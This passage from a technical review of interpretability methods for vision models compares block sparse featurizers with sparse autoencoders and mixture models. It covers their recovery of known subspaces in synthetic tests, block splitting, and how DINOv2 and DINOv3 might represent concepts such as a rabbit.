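- The block coordinates, measured along the principal components, show which variant is present. They turn the first three into amounts of red, green and blue, so that patches with similar contributions get similar colours.

If a block fires on rabbit ears, the heat map would show where the ears are, and a gradual change in hue from base to tip would suggest that the block also encodes position along the ear.

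PCA makes the axes reproducible for a given set of images, but doesn't guarantee that they are meaningful. If the contributions lie evenly around a circle, they vary equally in every direction of the plane, and the principal components are as arbitrary as the learned axes. The position around the circle carries the information there. The readings of strength and variant also aren't fully independent. The codes (3, 4) and (1.5, 2) point the same way and may well show the same variant at different strengths, but they get different coordinates. Dividing each code by its norm would separate variant from strength.

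A block's subspace always passes through the origin, which affects how many dimensions a concept needs. If a concept's variants form a circle whose plane doesn't pass through the origin, a block needs two dimensions for the circle and a third for its offset from the origin. Some of a block's dimensions may therefore encode little more than the concept's presence.

### Methods that choose one subspace instead of adding several

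Using subspaces as features predates the BSF. In *Multi-dimensional concept discovery (MCD)*, Vielhaben, Blücher and Strodthoff (2023) clustered a network's feature vectors and used the main directions of each cluster as the basis of a concept. According to Fel and colleagues, this was the first interpretability work to treat concepts as truly multi-dimensional. But each vector belongs to just one cluster, as in subspace clustering, so the method can't treat an activation as a sum of several concepts.

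Mixtures of factor analyzers (MFA) have the same limitation in a probabilistic form. Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, fitted them to two language models, with up to 32,000 regions in each. A region has a centre μ and a few directions of variation W, and the method assumes that a single region produced each activation:

$$x = \mu_r + W_r z + \varepsilon$$

Training starts from k-means clusters and adjusts the centres and directions to make the observed activations as probable as possible. For a new activation, the model computes the probability that each region produced it. These probabilities, which sum to one, are the weights in the reconstruction.

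Suppose two regions would contribute (3, 4, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 0). Equal weights give their average, (1.5, 2, 0.5, 0), whereas adding them gives (3, 4, 1, 0). The equal weights represent uncertainty about which region is responsible, and the model cannot represent both being present. However, a region's centre accounts for the offset, which requires an extra dimension in a BSF block. MFA directions can also be rotated without changing the model, and Shafran and colleagues say that the meaningful object is the whole local subspace, although they then label individual directions.

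### Other designs with groups

Independent subspace analysis, which Hyvärinen and Hoyer introduced in 2000, learned groups of filters directly from natural images, without a neural network. It combined each group's outputs into a single energy, much like a block norm. The results resembled complex cells in the visual cortex, which respond to an edge of a given orientation regardless of its exact location. The method achieved this invariance by discarding the position within each subspace, which a BSF keeps as its block coordinates.

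SMixAE, which Francel proposed for language models in 2026, is closer to a BSF. It divides its hidden units among many small "experts", compresses each expert's output to b numbers, and keeps the experts with the largest norms across a batch. However, the units first go through a leaky ReLU, which weakens negative values, and all the experts share part of one decoder. Fel and colleagues removed the leaky ReLU and selected experts separately for each activation. These changes made SMixAE's design more like that of their BSFs and improved its recovery of known shapes.

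The word "group" can mean something else entirely. Kaushik, Barch and Fanelli (2026), in *Decomposing Multimodal Embedding Spaces with Group-Sparse Autoencoders*, worked on CLIP, where SAEs often learn separate atoms for images and for text. They encode an image as z and its caption as w, and add this penalty:

$$\sum_i \sqrt{z_i^2 + w_i^2}$$

Each group contains an atom's code for the image and its code for the caption. If one atom has the value 3 for the image and 4 for the caption, the penalty is 5. If these values belong to two different atoms, the penalty is 7. The penalty therefore encourages the image and its caption to share atoms. The formula is the same as in the Group Lasso BSF, but every atom is still a single direction, so this method finds no subspaces.

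Labels can also enter through the training loss. *Guided Group Featurizers (GGF)* (Chang and Krutsylo, 2026) keeps the Vanilla BSF's architecture but uses object outlines to initialize and train it, so the featurizer is supervised.

### A guarantee for one concept at a time

The method most similar to the Vanilla BSF is SASA, which Dalili and Mahdavi (2026) present in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*. It also has a free encoder, blocks of directions and selection by norm. They trained it on two language models, in one case with 4,096 blocks of six directions and 20 active blocks per token.

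Dalili and Mahdavi prove that an ordinary SAE can lower its loss by splitting a concept even when it already has enough atoms to represent it. With one atom along each axis of a plane, the usual SAE penalty on the size of the code is 3 + 4 = 7 for the point (3, 4). Adding an atom along (0.6, 0.8) reduces the penalty to 5, even though the dictionary can represent no new points. They show that any such extra direction lowers the average loss when the concept is spread evenly over a sphere and the penalty is small enough. The proof doesn't cover TopK SAEs, which have no such penalty. Penalizing a block's norm doesn't create this incentive, because the norm for this point is 5 however the axes within the block are rotated.

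Blocks can still split a concept among themselves, and SASA has an additional term to discourage this:

$$\lambda_{\dim} \sum_g \lVert D_g E_g \rVert_*$$

E_g is the block's encoder, and the product D_g E_g maps an activation to the block's contribution. The nuclear norm ‖·‖_* adds up the singular values of this map, which measure how strongly it acts in each direction. The term weakens directions that do little for the reconstruction, so a block can end up with fewer dimensions than its nominal size. This worked only partly on artificial data, where the effective rank of blocks matched to one-dimensional concepts fell from 7.1 to 4.2.

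The same term discourages splitting a sphere between blocks. Half a sphere still extends in every direction of its subspace, so if two blocks each handle one half, both need all of those directions and the penalty applies twice. Dalili and Mahdavi prove that with one active block per activation, enough directions in the block and a small enough λ_dim, every solution with the lowest possible loss sends almost the whole sphere to a single block, which spans exactly the sphere's subspace.

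The Vanilla BSF's reconstruction loss would not merge two blocks that cover the same subspace and activate on different inputs, because together they reconstruct the sphere as perfectly as one block does.

The theorem describes the best possible solution, which training may not reach. It also covers only one concept, spread evenly over a sphere, with nothing else in the activation. If the activation were a sum of several concepts, the learned encoder would also have to pick out all the right blocks at once, and Dalili and Mahdavi leave that case open.

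## Tests on synthetic data with known subspaces

Only artificial data lets us measure exactly whether a featurizer learns the right subspaces and whether it can then pick out several of them in one activation. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) makes this point about SAEs. Two teams have run nearly the same experiment on BSFs: Fel and colleagues, who designed them, and Jerpelea and Ananthram, who turned to them after having little success regrouping the atoms of SAEs trained on vision models.

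### 128 known factors in 128 dimensions

Both experiments start from 128 factors, which represent concepts. Half are line segments, which need one direction each. The rest are curved shapes such as circles, disks, spheres, tori, helices and Swiss rolls (sheets rolled into a spiral), which need two or three directions each. Each factor gets its own randomly oriented subspace of a 128-dimensional space. The researchers generate 300,000 samples, each by choosing four factors, choosing a point on each, and adding the points.

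There are 10.7 million ways to choose four factors from 128. The samples cover at most 3% of these combinations, so a featurizer can't succeed by memorizing them. Fel and colleagues' factors also span about 237 dimensions in total, nearly twice as many as the space has, whereas the 48 manifolds in Bhalla and colleagues' earlier test just fitted.

Fel and colleagues kept the problem simple in other respects. They added no noise and made every factor equally common. They rescaled the shapes to the same typical size, because a Swiss roll's raw coordinates reach about 14 and would otherwise dominate the loss. They also centred each shape on the origin, because a BSF can need an extra dimension to represent an offset.

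### Scoring a block against a factor

The researchers know which factors went into each sample and what each one contributed. For a given factor i, they first find the block whose activity best predicts whether the factor is present. They then take the samples that contain the factor and compare its true contribution, m, with the contribution of that one block, m̂:

$$R^2_i = 1 - \frac{\sum_j \lVert m_i^{(j)} - \hat m_i^{(j)} \rVert^2}{\sum_j \lVert m_i^{(j)} - \bar m_i \rVert^2}$$

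Here j runs over the samples and m̄ is the factor's average contribution. This recovery R² is 1 if the block reproduces the factor perfectly and 0 if it does no better than always guessing the average. A block that holds only one of a circle's two directions gets 0.5, because cos θ and sin θ each carry half the variance.

Fel and colleagues computed the scores on 100,000 fresh samples and averaged them over the factors. For comparison, they scored an oracle that is given the four active subspaces and only has to divide the activation among them.

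An SAE has no blocks, so Fel and colleagues gave it as many of its best-fitting atoms as the factor has dimensions: one for a line, two for a circle, and three for a sphere. In their plain-language account, they describe this as an advantage for the SAE, because a BSF has to form its groups during training.

### What Fel and colleagues found

| Method | Mean recovery R² | After repair |
|---|---|---|
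| Oracle | 0.99 | |
| Three BSFs | 0.93 to 0.97 | |
| SMixAE | 0.71 | 0.85 |
| TopK SAE | 0.53 | |
| Mixture of factor analyzers (MFA) | 0.38 | 0.88 |

All three BSFs came close to the oracle, although they select their blocks in a single pass and without information about which factors are present. Training can therefore find the right subspaces under these conditions. The derivation of the block penalty did not show this because it assumed a given dictionary.

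The SAE's score of 0.53 is only slightly above what it would get by recovering every line perfectly and none of the curved shapes. That would score 0.5, because half the factors are lines, which suit single atoms. When Fel and colleagues plotted what the SAE had recovered of the curved shapes, they saw scattered fragments.

An SAE's performance depends on how many atoms it can use at once. Dalili and Mahdavi tested this with 256 known subspaces of one to 16 dimensions in a 768-dimensional space, making each data point by adding vectors from four subspaces and a little noise. With 64 active atoms, just enough for four 16-dimensional subspaces, a TopK SAE spread each 16-dimensional subspace over about 32 atoms. With 32 active atoms, that number rose to 647, and the share of the subspace's variance that the SAE explained fell from 93% to 47%. Four-dimensional subspaces were spread over about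 eight atoms in both cases. This fits the argument that limiting the number of active atoms pushes an SAE towards tiling, and it shows that the largest subspaces are affected first.

### Why a mixture cannot represent a sum

SMixAE and MFA both did worse than the BSFs, even though they also have multi-dimensional parts. Fel and colleagues made two changes to SMixAE (signed codes and separate selection for each sample) but report only their combined effect, so it's unclear how much each one contributed. The modified version still did worse than every BSF.

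A deeper problem is that MFA assumes one region produced each activation, so it averages regions instead of adding them. Suppose MFA had learned one perfect region for each factor. Given a sample with four factors, it would do best by putting a weight of 1/4 on each of the four regions. It would then miss three quarters of every contribution, which leaves (3/4)² = 9/16 of the variance unexplained, for an R² of 0.44. Putting all the weight on one region would be worse, because the other three factors would be lost. The measured values are close to this idealized figure, at 0.38 for single factors and about 0.47 for whole activations.

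More regions wouldn't solve this, for the same reason that more prototypes wouldn't help SpaDE. Covering every set of four factors would take 10.7 million regions.

Fel and colleagues' repair keeps the subspaces MFA learned but changes how they are combined. For each activation, it selects the few subspaces that fit best and models the activation as a sum of their contributions, solved jointly by least squares. A short round of further training can follow. The score of 0.88 suggests that MFA had found largely usable subspaces but combined them wrongly. Fel and colleagues call the repair a heuristic because it abandons the assumption on which MFA was trained. They leave for future work a probabilistic model in which several factors add together.

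### An independent test with lower scores

Jerpelea and Ananthram used the Grassmannian BSF with G = 256, b = 3 and k = 4. They chose these values to suit the data, so that there are two blocks for every factor, each block has enough dimensions for any factor, and k matches the number of factors in each sample. They compared it with an SAE with the same numbers of parameters and active coefficients.

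They made a second dataset in which some factors tend to occur together, a case Bhalla and colleagues had not covered when they tested regrouping atoms.

| Method | Mean recovery R², independent factors | Mean recovery R², co-occurring factors |
|---|---|---|
| BSF | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| SAE, atoms grouped by partial correlation | 0.65 | 0.59 |
| SAE, atoms grouped by ValuePCA | 0.60 | 0.41 |
| SAE, raw atoms | 0.36 | 0.36 |

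Grouping the atoms after training recovers much of what the raw SAE loses, so the SAE's code still contains a good part of the geometry. But co-occurring factors hurt both grouping methods, ValuePCA more than partial correlation. The BSF, which forms its groups during training, lost nothing.

The ranking agrees with Fel and colleagues', but the scores are much lower. For the SAE, part of the difference is probably due to the scoring. Fel and colleagues scored it using up to three of its best atoms for each factor. Jerpelea and Ananthram did not do this for their "raw atoms", and a single atom can explain at most half of a circle.

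The gap between the BSFs is harder to explain. The two teams score blocks in almost the same way, and the choice of variant can't fully explain the gap, because the Grassmannian variant is among the three that reached at least 0.93 in Fel and colleagues' tests. Some loss is unavoidable with this variant, because its fixed encoder can't remove what other factors contribute to a block. In 128 dimensions, a three-dimensional block picks up on average 3/128 of the squared length of any unrelated factor. With three other factors present, that adds up to 7% of the variance, so even a perfect dictionary would score only about 0.93, and Jerpelea and Ananthram's BSF scores well below that.

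Tuning is a more likely cause. Fel and colleagues trained for a few hundred passes through the data and reported each method at its best setting from a sweep over G, b and k. For the Vanilla BSF, this was G = 256, b = 4 and k = 4, which differs from Jerpelea and Ananthram's setting only in having one spare dimension per block. Jerpelea and Ananthram varied G and k, which didn't improve their results, but they didn't vary b across the whole dictionary. Reporting the best of many runs also tends to raise a score if runs differ by luck, and theirs did. Neither team changed these things one at a time, so we can't tell from the papers which of them matters.

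### The same factor, split in some runs and whole in others

Separate training runs of an SAE often produce quite different dictionaries. Bhalla and colleagues attribute this to tiling, since atoms can cover one manifold in many equally good ways. A BSF that learned whole subspaces should be more stable. Jerpelea and Ananthram tested this by training ten BSFs on the same data with different random seeds.

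Judged by when they fired, most blocks in one run had a clear counterpart in another. Lines, spheres, helices and tori were almost always recovered by a single block each. The remaining shapes, including circles, disks and Swiss rolls, were recovered in only some runs. Circles and disks might be less stable because they leave one of a block's three dimensions unused, but that would not explain the Swiss rolls, which need all three.

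They then counted how many blocks each factor needed to reach an R² of 0.8. The counts were one, two, or more than eight, and more than eight counted as not recovered. A single block was enough for every factor in at least one run, so no shape is inherently too hard for a block. Whether a factor splits seems to depend on the starting point. Results on the co-occurring factors were similar, so correlations in the data don't cause the splitting either.

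Splitting also persisted with 128, 256 and 512 blocks, even though 128 would have allowed exactly one block per factor. Raising k from 4 to 6 and then 8 made it worse. At k = 8 every factor was split, perhaps because eight selections for four factors leave two for each. This is worrying for work on real networks, where nobody knows how many concepts a patch contains and a researcher can easily set k too high.

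Dalili and Mahdavi saw much less splitting in their test. When their groups were at least as wide as the factors, each factor took 1.0 to 1.2 groups to span, even without the penalty on rank. However, they counted how many groups it took to cover 90% of a factor's subspace and didn't check whether one group handled every sample. Their factors also had more room, and they trained on about 12 million samples instead of 300,000.

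### How a split forms

Jerpelea and Ananthram followed 83 pairs of blocks that ended up sharing a factor. Around the third pass through the data, both blocks began to respond to the factor. The overlap between their subspaces rose to about 0.3, roughly twice that of random pairs, then fell until the subspaces were almost perpendicular.

The two blocks hold different directions of the same shape, whereas tiles in an SAE would each cover a different stretch of it. Jerpelea and Ananthram plotted what each block had captured for a helix and a Swiss roll. Each plot showed a flattened version of the shape, and adding the two contributions recovered the whole. On a real network, someone who inspected only one block might find a coherent pattern and never learn that the other block held the rest of the concept's variation.

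They propose that both blocks learn the factor's strongest directions of variation early, because this reduces the loss most. But the blocks are never identical. Each is updated only on samples where it fires, and these updates reinforce whatever it does differently from the other. Eventually each block covers variation that the other misses, so removing either would raise the loss and training keeps both.

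Jerpelea and Ananthram acknowledge that this doesn't fully explain their results. Two perpendicular halves reconstruct a sample best when both are active, but with k = 4 and four factors present, using two blocks on one factor leaves another factor without a block. The paired blocks fired together only somewhat more often than chance, so on many samples the BSF reconstructed only part of the factor. It remains unclear why training settles on this arrangement when one block could reconstruct the whole factor. They also tried removing the auxiliary loss that trains unused blocks and, separately, the gradual adjustment of k during training, but neither change made a significant difference.

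Few factors can have been split between blocks in Fel and colleagues' runs. A factor divided evenly between two blocks would score about 0.5, so their average of 0.93 allows at most about one such factor in eight. The right training setup may therefore prevent splitting.

### Tournament Top-K

Jerpelea and Ananthram's remedy, the Tournament Top-K selection rule, acts while the two blocks overlap. The rule skips a block for a given sample if its overlap with a higher-ranked block already accepted is above 0.1. If the overlap is above 0.5, the rule permanently excludes the block with fewer wins. This overlap measure counts only directions that the blocks use, so its values aren't comparable with the 0.3 above.

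Only about a third of the pairs that exceed 0.1 are true splits, so a permanent decision at that point would usually be a mistake. The temporary exclusions help distinguish the true splits from the other pairs. If two blocks share a factor, the rule prevents them from reconstructing it together, so the block that wins has to reconstruct the whole factor alone. Each block wins some of the time, so both grow towards the full subspace and their overlap rises above 0.5, which pairs don't reach without the tournament. If two blocks don't share a factor, excluding one rarely matters, and their overlap falls until the tournament stops pairing them.

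On the dataset with co-occurring factors, the share of well-recovered manifolds rose from 0.77 to 0.90. (The starting share equals the mean R² of 0.77 only by coincidence.) This is a large improvement, but the rule relies on different concepts having nearly separate subspaces. This holds for the random subspaces in this test, but two concepts in a real network, such as rabbit ears and dog ears, might share directions. If both were present, the tournament could wrongly suppress one.

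### Several factors in one block

A block can also hold too much, like the three-dimensional blocks in which Jerpelea and Ananthram found up to three unrelated lines.

Recovery R² barely drops when several lines share a block. Suppose three do. In samples that contain the first line, the block's contribution is wrong only if one of the other two is also present, and each is present in about 2.4% of those samples. The average error is then around 5% of the line's variance, so each line would still score about 0.95. In both teams' results, therefore, a high R² shows that a block contains a factor but doesn't rule out others.

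Jerpelea and Ananthram tried unsuccessfully to mix block sizes, using 128 one-dimensional, 38 two-dimensional and 90 three-dimensional blocks. With ordinary selection by norm, most of the lines still ended up in three-dimensional blocks, and recovery of the curved factors collapsed. Besides dividing each norm by √b, they tried two other changes, neither of which worked: subtracting a penalty proportional to b, and replacing the fixed k with learned thresholds and a penalty on the number of active blocks.

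Dalili and Mahdavi instead penalize rank to shrink wide blocks. With the penalty, blocks matched to eight-dimensional factors kept an effective rank of 7.9, compared with 8.1 without it. However, blocks matched to one-dimensional factors still used about four dimensions.

Merging gets worse when one featurizer describes two networks. Jerpelea and Ananthram built a block version of a crosscoder, which describes the activations of two networks with one shared code and a separate decoder for each. They gave it synthetic data with 64 factors common to both networks and 32 exclusive to each. It often combined a factor from one network with an unrelated factor from the other in the same block, because one decoder could use some of the block's coordinates while the other used the rest. Reserving some blocks for each network made this much rarer.

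### What favourable data can establish

The BSFs were tested on synthetic data that matched their assumptions, with each sample a sum of a few independent factors that each lay in a small flat subspace. Good scores show that training can find such subspaces if they exist, but not that DINOv3's activations contain any. The failures are more informative, because splitting occurred even without noise or correlations and with k set to the right value. The usual complications of real data are therefore not needed to produce it. Jerpelea and Ananthram also report that most features they examined in DINOv3 and CLIP were spread over several blocks.

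Small changes to synthetic data can determine whether a method appears to work. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) used 3,200 single-direction features in 100 dimensions, with 20 active at a time. Three kinds of SAE explained 67% to 73% of the variance but recovered almost none of the true features. When every feature was equally common, a TopK SAE recovered nearly all of them. Fel and colleagues' 128 factors are also equally common, which is surely not true of concepts in photographs.

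Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) argue in *SynthSAEBench* that the usual synthetic tests are too small and unrealistic to be meaningful. One version of their benchmark has 16,384 features, some of which tend to occur together or form hierarchies. They found that SAEs based on matching pursuit improved their reconstructions on this version by exploiting noise from superposition, without learning the true features. A similar test for BSFs would be valuable, but it would require adding multi-dimensional features to the benchmark, because its current features are all single directions.

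Dalili and Mahdavi tested one violation of the assumptions by giving their featurizer factors that were too large for its groups. With groups of eight directions and only four active at once, factors of 12 and 16 dimensions took up about two groups each, and the featurizer explained 83% to 84% of their variance, compared with 96% to 98% when the groups had 16 directions. On a real network, each of those groups would look like a separate feature, and researchers could not tell from the reconstruction loss that they belonged together.

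## How a rabbit is divided, and what other inspected subspaces show

Unlike with synthetic data, the true features of photographs aren't known, so researchers usually start by looking at the patches that activate a block. Fel and colleagues introduce their featurizers this way, with a picture of a rabbit.

### Two atoms and two blocks

Maps of two SAE atoms and two blocks are overlaid on a picture of a rabbit. The atoms' maps are in red, darker where the atom is more active. One atom picks out the rabbit's ears and the other its face. The two blocks pick out the same parts, but their maps use different colours for different block coordinates. Inside the face block, the nose and the eyes lie in different regions of the subspace.

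Fel and colleagues don't state in the caption which network or layer they used. The most likely candidate is the last layer of DINOv3's ViT-B, with a Grassmannian BSF and b = 3, because this is their default for DINOv3. If so, the block has only three coordinates, and the colours can show all of them.

The face block distinguishes the nose from the eyes while still representing both as parts of a face, which a single atom can't do. But the picture shows only two of the SAE's atoms. If the SAE divides the face among many atoms, it has others for noses and eyes, so the comparison shows a limit of one atom, not of the whole dictionary.

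Block coordinates reflect strength as well as variant, so the nose and eyes might differ in colour only because one activated the block more strongly.

Neighbouring patches also tend to get similar colours without a featurizer. *Into the Rabbit Hull*, a study of DINOv2, ran PCA on the patch activations of single images and coloured each patch by its first three components. The colours changed smoothly and followed the outlines of objects. In a picture of a rabbit, they still did so after the researchers removed information about patch position. A tidy colour map of one rabbit is therefore weak evidence for a face subspace.

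Finding the same colour on the noses of many other rabbits would be more convincing. That test would still need a baseline, because a single PCA fitted to five pictures of snow leopards gave the animals consistent coordinates.

### Four ways to divide a rabbit

A rabbit could end up spread over a featurizer's dimensions in at least four ways, and several of them could apply at once.

The network may represent the parts of a rabbit separately. If so, one block should fire on ears and another on faces across many photographs. The figure shows this pattern for one rabbit.

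A single block may also contain several variants. The face block, for example, seems to contain both the nose and the eyes. If so, each position in the subspace should match the same facial feature on different rabbits. The figure shows different positions within one face, but not whether they match the same features on another rabbit's face.

Other blocks may represent attributes that rabbits share with other things, such as being brown or fluffy. A block for brown fur would fire on many of the same patches as the ear block, and also on bears. Finding such blocks requires listing every block active on a rabbit patch and checking what else activates each one. The figure includes only two blocks and no other animals, so it doesn't establish that the "rabbit ears" block is specific to rabbits. It might respond equally well to the ears of foxes or donkeys.

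The last possibility is accidental block splitting, which Jerpelea and Ananthram found on synthetic data. Perhaps DINOv3 has one subspace for rabbits' heads and training divided it between two blocks. Firing patterns can't rule this out, because the split blocks in the synthetic tests fired together only somewhat more often than chance. Retraining with different random seeds would be more informative. If some runs produced a single block for the whole head, the division would come from training rather than from DINOv3.

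Fel and colleagues show maps from only one BSF. The SAE similarly divides the rabbit into ears and face, which is mild evidence that the BSF's division is not an accident. But SAEs tend to divide things anyway, and someone probably picked these two atoms because they matched the blocks.

Fel and colleagues don't describe how they chose the rabbit as an illustration. Neither their paper nor their post gives the number of blocks a rabbit needs or a score for any class of rabbit. They looked for the best block for each ImageNet class but report only overall results.

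A Grassmannian BSF activates exactly k blocks on every patch, whether the patch shows a rabbit or a blank wall, so counting the active blocks wouldn't help. Fel and colleagues tried values of k from 8 to 64. It would be more useful to count how many blocks it takes to reconstruct most of an ear patch's activation, or how many someone must remove before a classifier stops recognizing the rabbit.

### Arches, hands and a wolf

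Some of the other examples show a pattern repeating across different objects, which the rabbit example does not. Fel and colleagues describe a DINOv3 block that fires on arches, with coordinates that change gradually from the base (red) through the middle (yellow) to the top (green). The same order appears in viaducts and in the arcades of church naves. Because these structures look different, the block seems to encode position along an arch in general.

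However, the base of an arch is nearly always lower in the picture than its top, so a block that combined "arch" with "height in the picture" could produce the same colours. This is plausible because the last layers of DINOv2 retain some information about a patch's position, which *Into the Rabbit Hull* found occupies about two dimensions there. A viaduct with two tiers would distinguish the explanations, since the tops of its lower arches are below the bases of its upper ones. If the colours start again at red on the upper tier, the block represents position within the arch.

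A second block covers hands holding an object, and its coordinates run from the wrist to the fingertips. Height in the picture is a less likely explanation here, because hands can point in any direction. Without pictures of empty hands, we can't tell whether the block represents hands or the act of holding something.

Fel and colleagues plot each block's contributions as a cloud of points and add a line for the closest SAE atom that lies in the block's subspace. The clouds are rarely as thin as a line, which fits their estimate that blocks use about three dimensions on average. The atom covers only one axis of the cloud, although, as with the rabbit, other SAE atoms may cover the rest.

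Their example with a moving subject is a video of a wolf. They ranked the blocks by average contribution to the reconstruction over the whole video and showed the top five. Colours within the blocks follow the wolf's body, tail, ears, face and legs as it moves. From this description, each of these five areas may have its own block, much like the rabbit's ears and face, or each block may cover several areas and distinguish them by its coordinates.

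The wolf is better evidence than the rabbit in one respect, because Fel and colleagues selected the blocks by rank and so couldn't leave out a large but incoherent one. The movement also helps, since a tail that keeps its colour while crossing the frame can't be coloured by a fixed position. But successive frames are nearly identical and all show the same animal in the same setting, so hundreds of frames are much weaker evidence than hundreds of photographs of different wolves. The display was also cut off at five blocks, so it doesn't show how many blocks represent a wolf.

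### From cabbage to cauliflower

Natural image patches are ambiguous evidence because they contain many things at once. If a block fires on cabbages in a vegetable garden, it might be responding to the leaves, the soil or the light. Fel and colleagues therefore also use feature visualization to create artificial images for particular points in a block's subspace.

The researchers first draw a path through the cloud of contributions that real patches produce, and pick points along it. Each point is a target, here a vector of 768 numbers. They run an artificial image through DINOv3 and measure how well its activations line up with the target. They then calculate which small change to each pixel would improve the match, make those changes, and repeat many times.

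Without constraints, this procedure tends to produce fine, noisy patterns that strongly affect the network but that people can't recognize. Fel and colleagues use a version called MACO (magnitude constrained optimization). It treats an image as a sum of waves, keeps the strength of each wave at a level typical of photographs, and changes only how the waves line up.

In the main example, the images change smoothly from leafy cabbage to cauliflower florets as the target moves through a single block. Natural patches from the same regions of the subspace show the same two vegetables. Other examples include animal fur and markings, boats, cords, bedding, foliage, branches and repeated textures on manufactured objects.

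A synthesized image shows what is enough to produce a given activation, without background details such as soil or a market stall. The natural patches show that real photographs produce similar activations, so the synthesized image isn't just an artifact of the optimization.

The images at both ends of the path are recognizable and match the photographs, which is stronger evidence that the subspace is meaningful than the smooth change between them. Optimizing for two nearby targets is almost the same problem, so it should usually produce similar images even in a subspace with no meaning. Running the same procedure on randomly chosen subspaces would show how much smoothness to expect, but Fel and colleagues don't report this comparison.

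This block also raises the question of what counts as one concept. ImageNet has separate classes for cabbage and cauliflower, so a strict comparison with its labels would penalize the block for mixing them, but botanists class them as the same species. Jerpelea and Ananthram found on synthetic data that a block can also hold unrelated concepts, but then the cloud should consist mostly of separate shapes. A well-filled region between cabbage and cauliflower would suggest that DINOv3 represents them as variants of one thing.

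Fel and colleagues call the blocks in their gallery representative but don't explain how they selected them. They trained dictionaries with as many as 32,768 blocks, so even several dozen good examples wouldn't show what a typical block looks like. A random sample, including the blocks nobody could interpret, would show this better than a larger gallery.

### The rabbit in DINOv2

Eight months before the BSFs, *Into the Rabbit Hull*, by an overlapping team, proposed a different account of how a rabbit is represented. Its SAE had 32,000 atoms and was trained on DINOv2's activations for 1.4 million ImageNet images. The SAE used about eight atoms at a time and explained more than 88% of the variance. To make the dictionary more stable between training runs, the researchers required every atom to be a weighted average of real activations.

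They then trained a linear classifier on DINOv2 and measured how much each atom contributed to each class. An atom scored highly if it was active often and strongly and its direction pushed the classifier towards that class. For a typical class, two atoms stood out. One fired on the object, such as the rabbit. The other fired almost everywhere except on the object, but only if the object was in the picture.

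The rabbit has the most effect on the activation of these "Elsewhere" atoms, even though they fire on the patches around it and are easy to mistake for background detectors. The researchers found this by hiding random parts of each image, using 8,000 variations, and recording how the activation changed. Self-attention had evidently carried information about the rabbit to patches that show only its surroundings.

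A rabbit is therefore spread over patches as well as dimensions. The heat maps in this section show where a block fires, not which part of the image made it fire. Fel and colleagues' ear block might depend on the rabbit's face, and hiding the face would be a simple test.

Unlike the earlier example, where one atom fires on the rabbit, the later figure has separate atoms for the ears and face. The two studies used different dictionaries and probably different networks, so we can't tell which caused the difference. Still, the comparison suggests that SAEs don't always divide a rabbit at the same level of detail.

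The 32,000-atom dictionary differed in several ways from a set of nearly perpendicular directions. The researchers computed an arrangement of that many directions in 768 dimensions in which no two have a cosine above about 0.066. The learned atoms overlapped much more, and some formed tight clusters. Others came in pairs that pointed in almost exactly opposite directions, such as one atom for white shirts and one for black shirts. An SAE with non-negative codes needs two atoms for the two ends of such an axis, whereas a block with signed codes could represent both with one dimension.

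The correlation between how often two atoms fired together and how close they were in direction was only 0.28, so directions alone would be a poor guide to which atoms belong to the same rabbit.

### A rabbit among animals

These observations led the team to propose the Minkowski representation hypothesis, which gives a precise form to the idea of a patch as a rabbit among animals, brown among colours and fluffy among textures. Each of these families contributes a weighted average of its landmarks, and the activation is the sum of the averages:

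$$x = \sum_{i \in S}\; \sum_{j \in T_i} w_j\, a_j, \qquad w_j \ge 0, \qquad \sum_{j \in T_i} w_j = 1$$

Each a_j is a landmark, which the researchers call an archetype. T_i is one family of landmarks, such as the animals, and S is the small set of families in use. The weights in a family are nonnegative and add up to one, so each average is a convex mixture. A family's possible mixtures fill a bounded region with the landmarks at its corners, such as a triangle for three landmarks. Adding every point of one region to every point of another gives their Minkowski sum, hence the name.

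A region differs from a block mainly in having edges. A block's subspace extends forever, so its code can always double in length, which would normally mean that the concept is twice as strong. In a region, a patch can't be more of a rabbit than the rabbit landmark, because moving further in that direction leaves the set of activations that the network produces.

The two accounts can still both be right. Three landmarks span at most three dimensions, so a three-dimensional block could contain the whole triangle, with the activations occupying only part of its subspace. The cabbage and cauliflower might be two such landmarks. But a family of a thousand animals could need hundreds of dimensions, in which case a BSF with small blocks would have to split it, and a "rabbit ears" block might be one of the pieces.

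The theoretical support for the hypothesis comes from self-attention. Each attention head (one of several attention steps that run in parallel) outputs a convex mixture of vectors, which is a weighted average with positive weights that add up to one. The layer adds the heads' outputs together, so it produces a sum of convex mixtures.

This result does not fully establish the hypothesis. A head averages vectors computed from the image, so the corners of its region move from one image to the next, while a dictionary of landmarks has to stay fixed. After the attention step, a small nonlinear network changes each vector and may not preserve the regions.

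### Three tests of the landmark account

The researchers ran three tests on DINOv2's last layer. In the first, a straight line from one activation to another soon left the area where real activations lie. Paths made of short hops between similar activations stayed close to the data, which is unsurprising because they pass through real activations by design.

The first half is a little awkward for the hypothesis. A sum of convex regions is convex, so a straight line between two of its points should never leave it. The result can still fit the hypothesis, because different activations may use different families of landmarks, so the whole set need not be convex. But a curved manifold inside a block's subspace would produce the same result.

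The second test used archetypal analysis, which reconstructs data as convex mixtures of a few landmarks. It corresponds to the simplest form of the hypothesis, with only one family. With ten landmarks per image, it reconstructed the activations at least as well as the SAE.

The comparison with the SAE's dictionary of 32,000 atoms is uneven, because the landmarks could be different for every image, while the SAE had to use one dictionary for all of them. Ten landmarks also span only a nine-dimensional affine subspace, and PCA finds the best-fitting one, so nine principal components would do at least as well. The test is good evidence that the activations within one image have few dimensions, but weaker evidence that they have corners.

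Finally, the researchers sorted the landmarks by how they were used and found groups that tended to be active together, as expected if the landmarks form families. They describe all three results as preliminary and acknowledge that other geometries could produce the same patterns.

Even if the hypothesis is true, it may be impossible to identify the families from one layer's activations. For example, a regular hexagon is the Minkowski sum of two triangles, one pointing up and the other down, but also of three line segments. Someone who saw only a hexagonal cloud of activations couldn't tell whether the network had two families of three landmarks or three families of two. The researchers prove that this ambiguity is general, and suggest using attention weights and earlier layers to resolve it.

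The ambiguity concerns the shape of the whole set, and sparsity can reduce it. If some patches used only one of the two triangles, their activations would reveal that triangle directly. BSFs depend on such examples, which the sparse synthetic data provided. Sparsity would not help with families that are always active together. For example, if every animal patch has both a species and a texture, there may be no patches that show either one alone.

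### Can "rabbit" and "furry" both be features?

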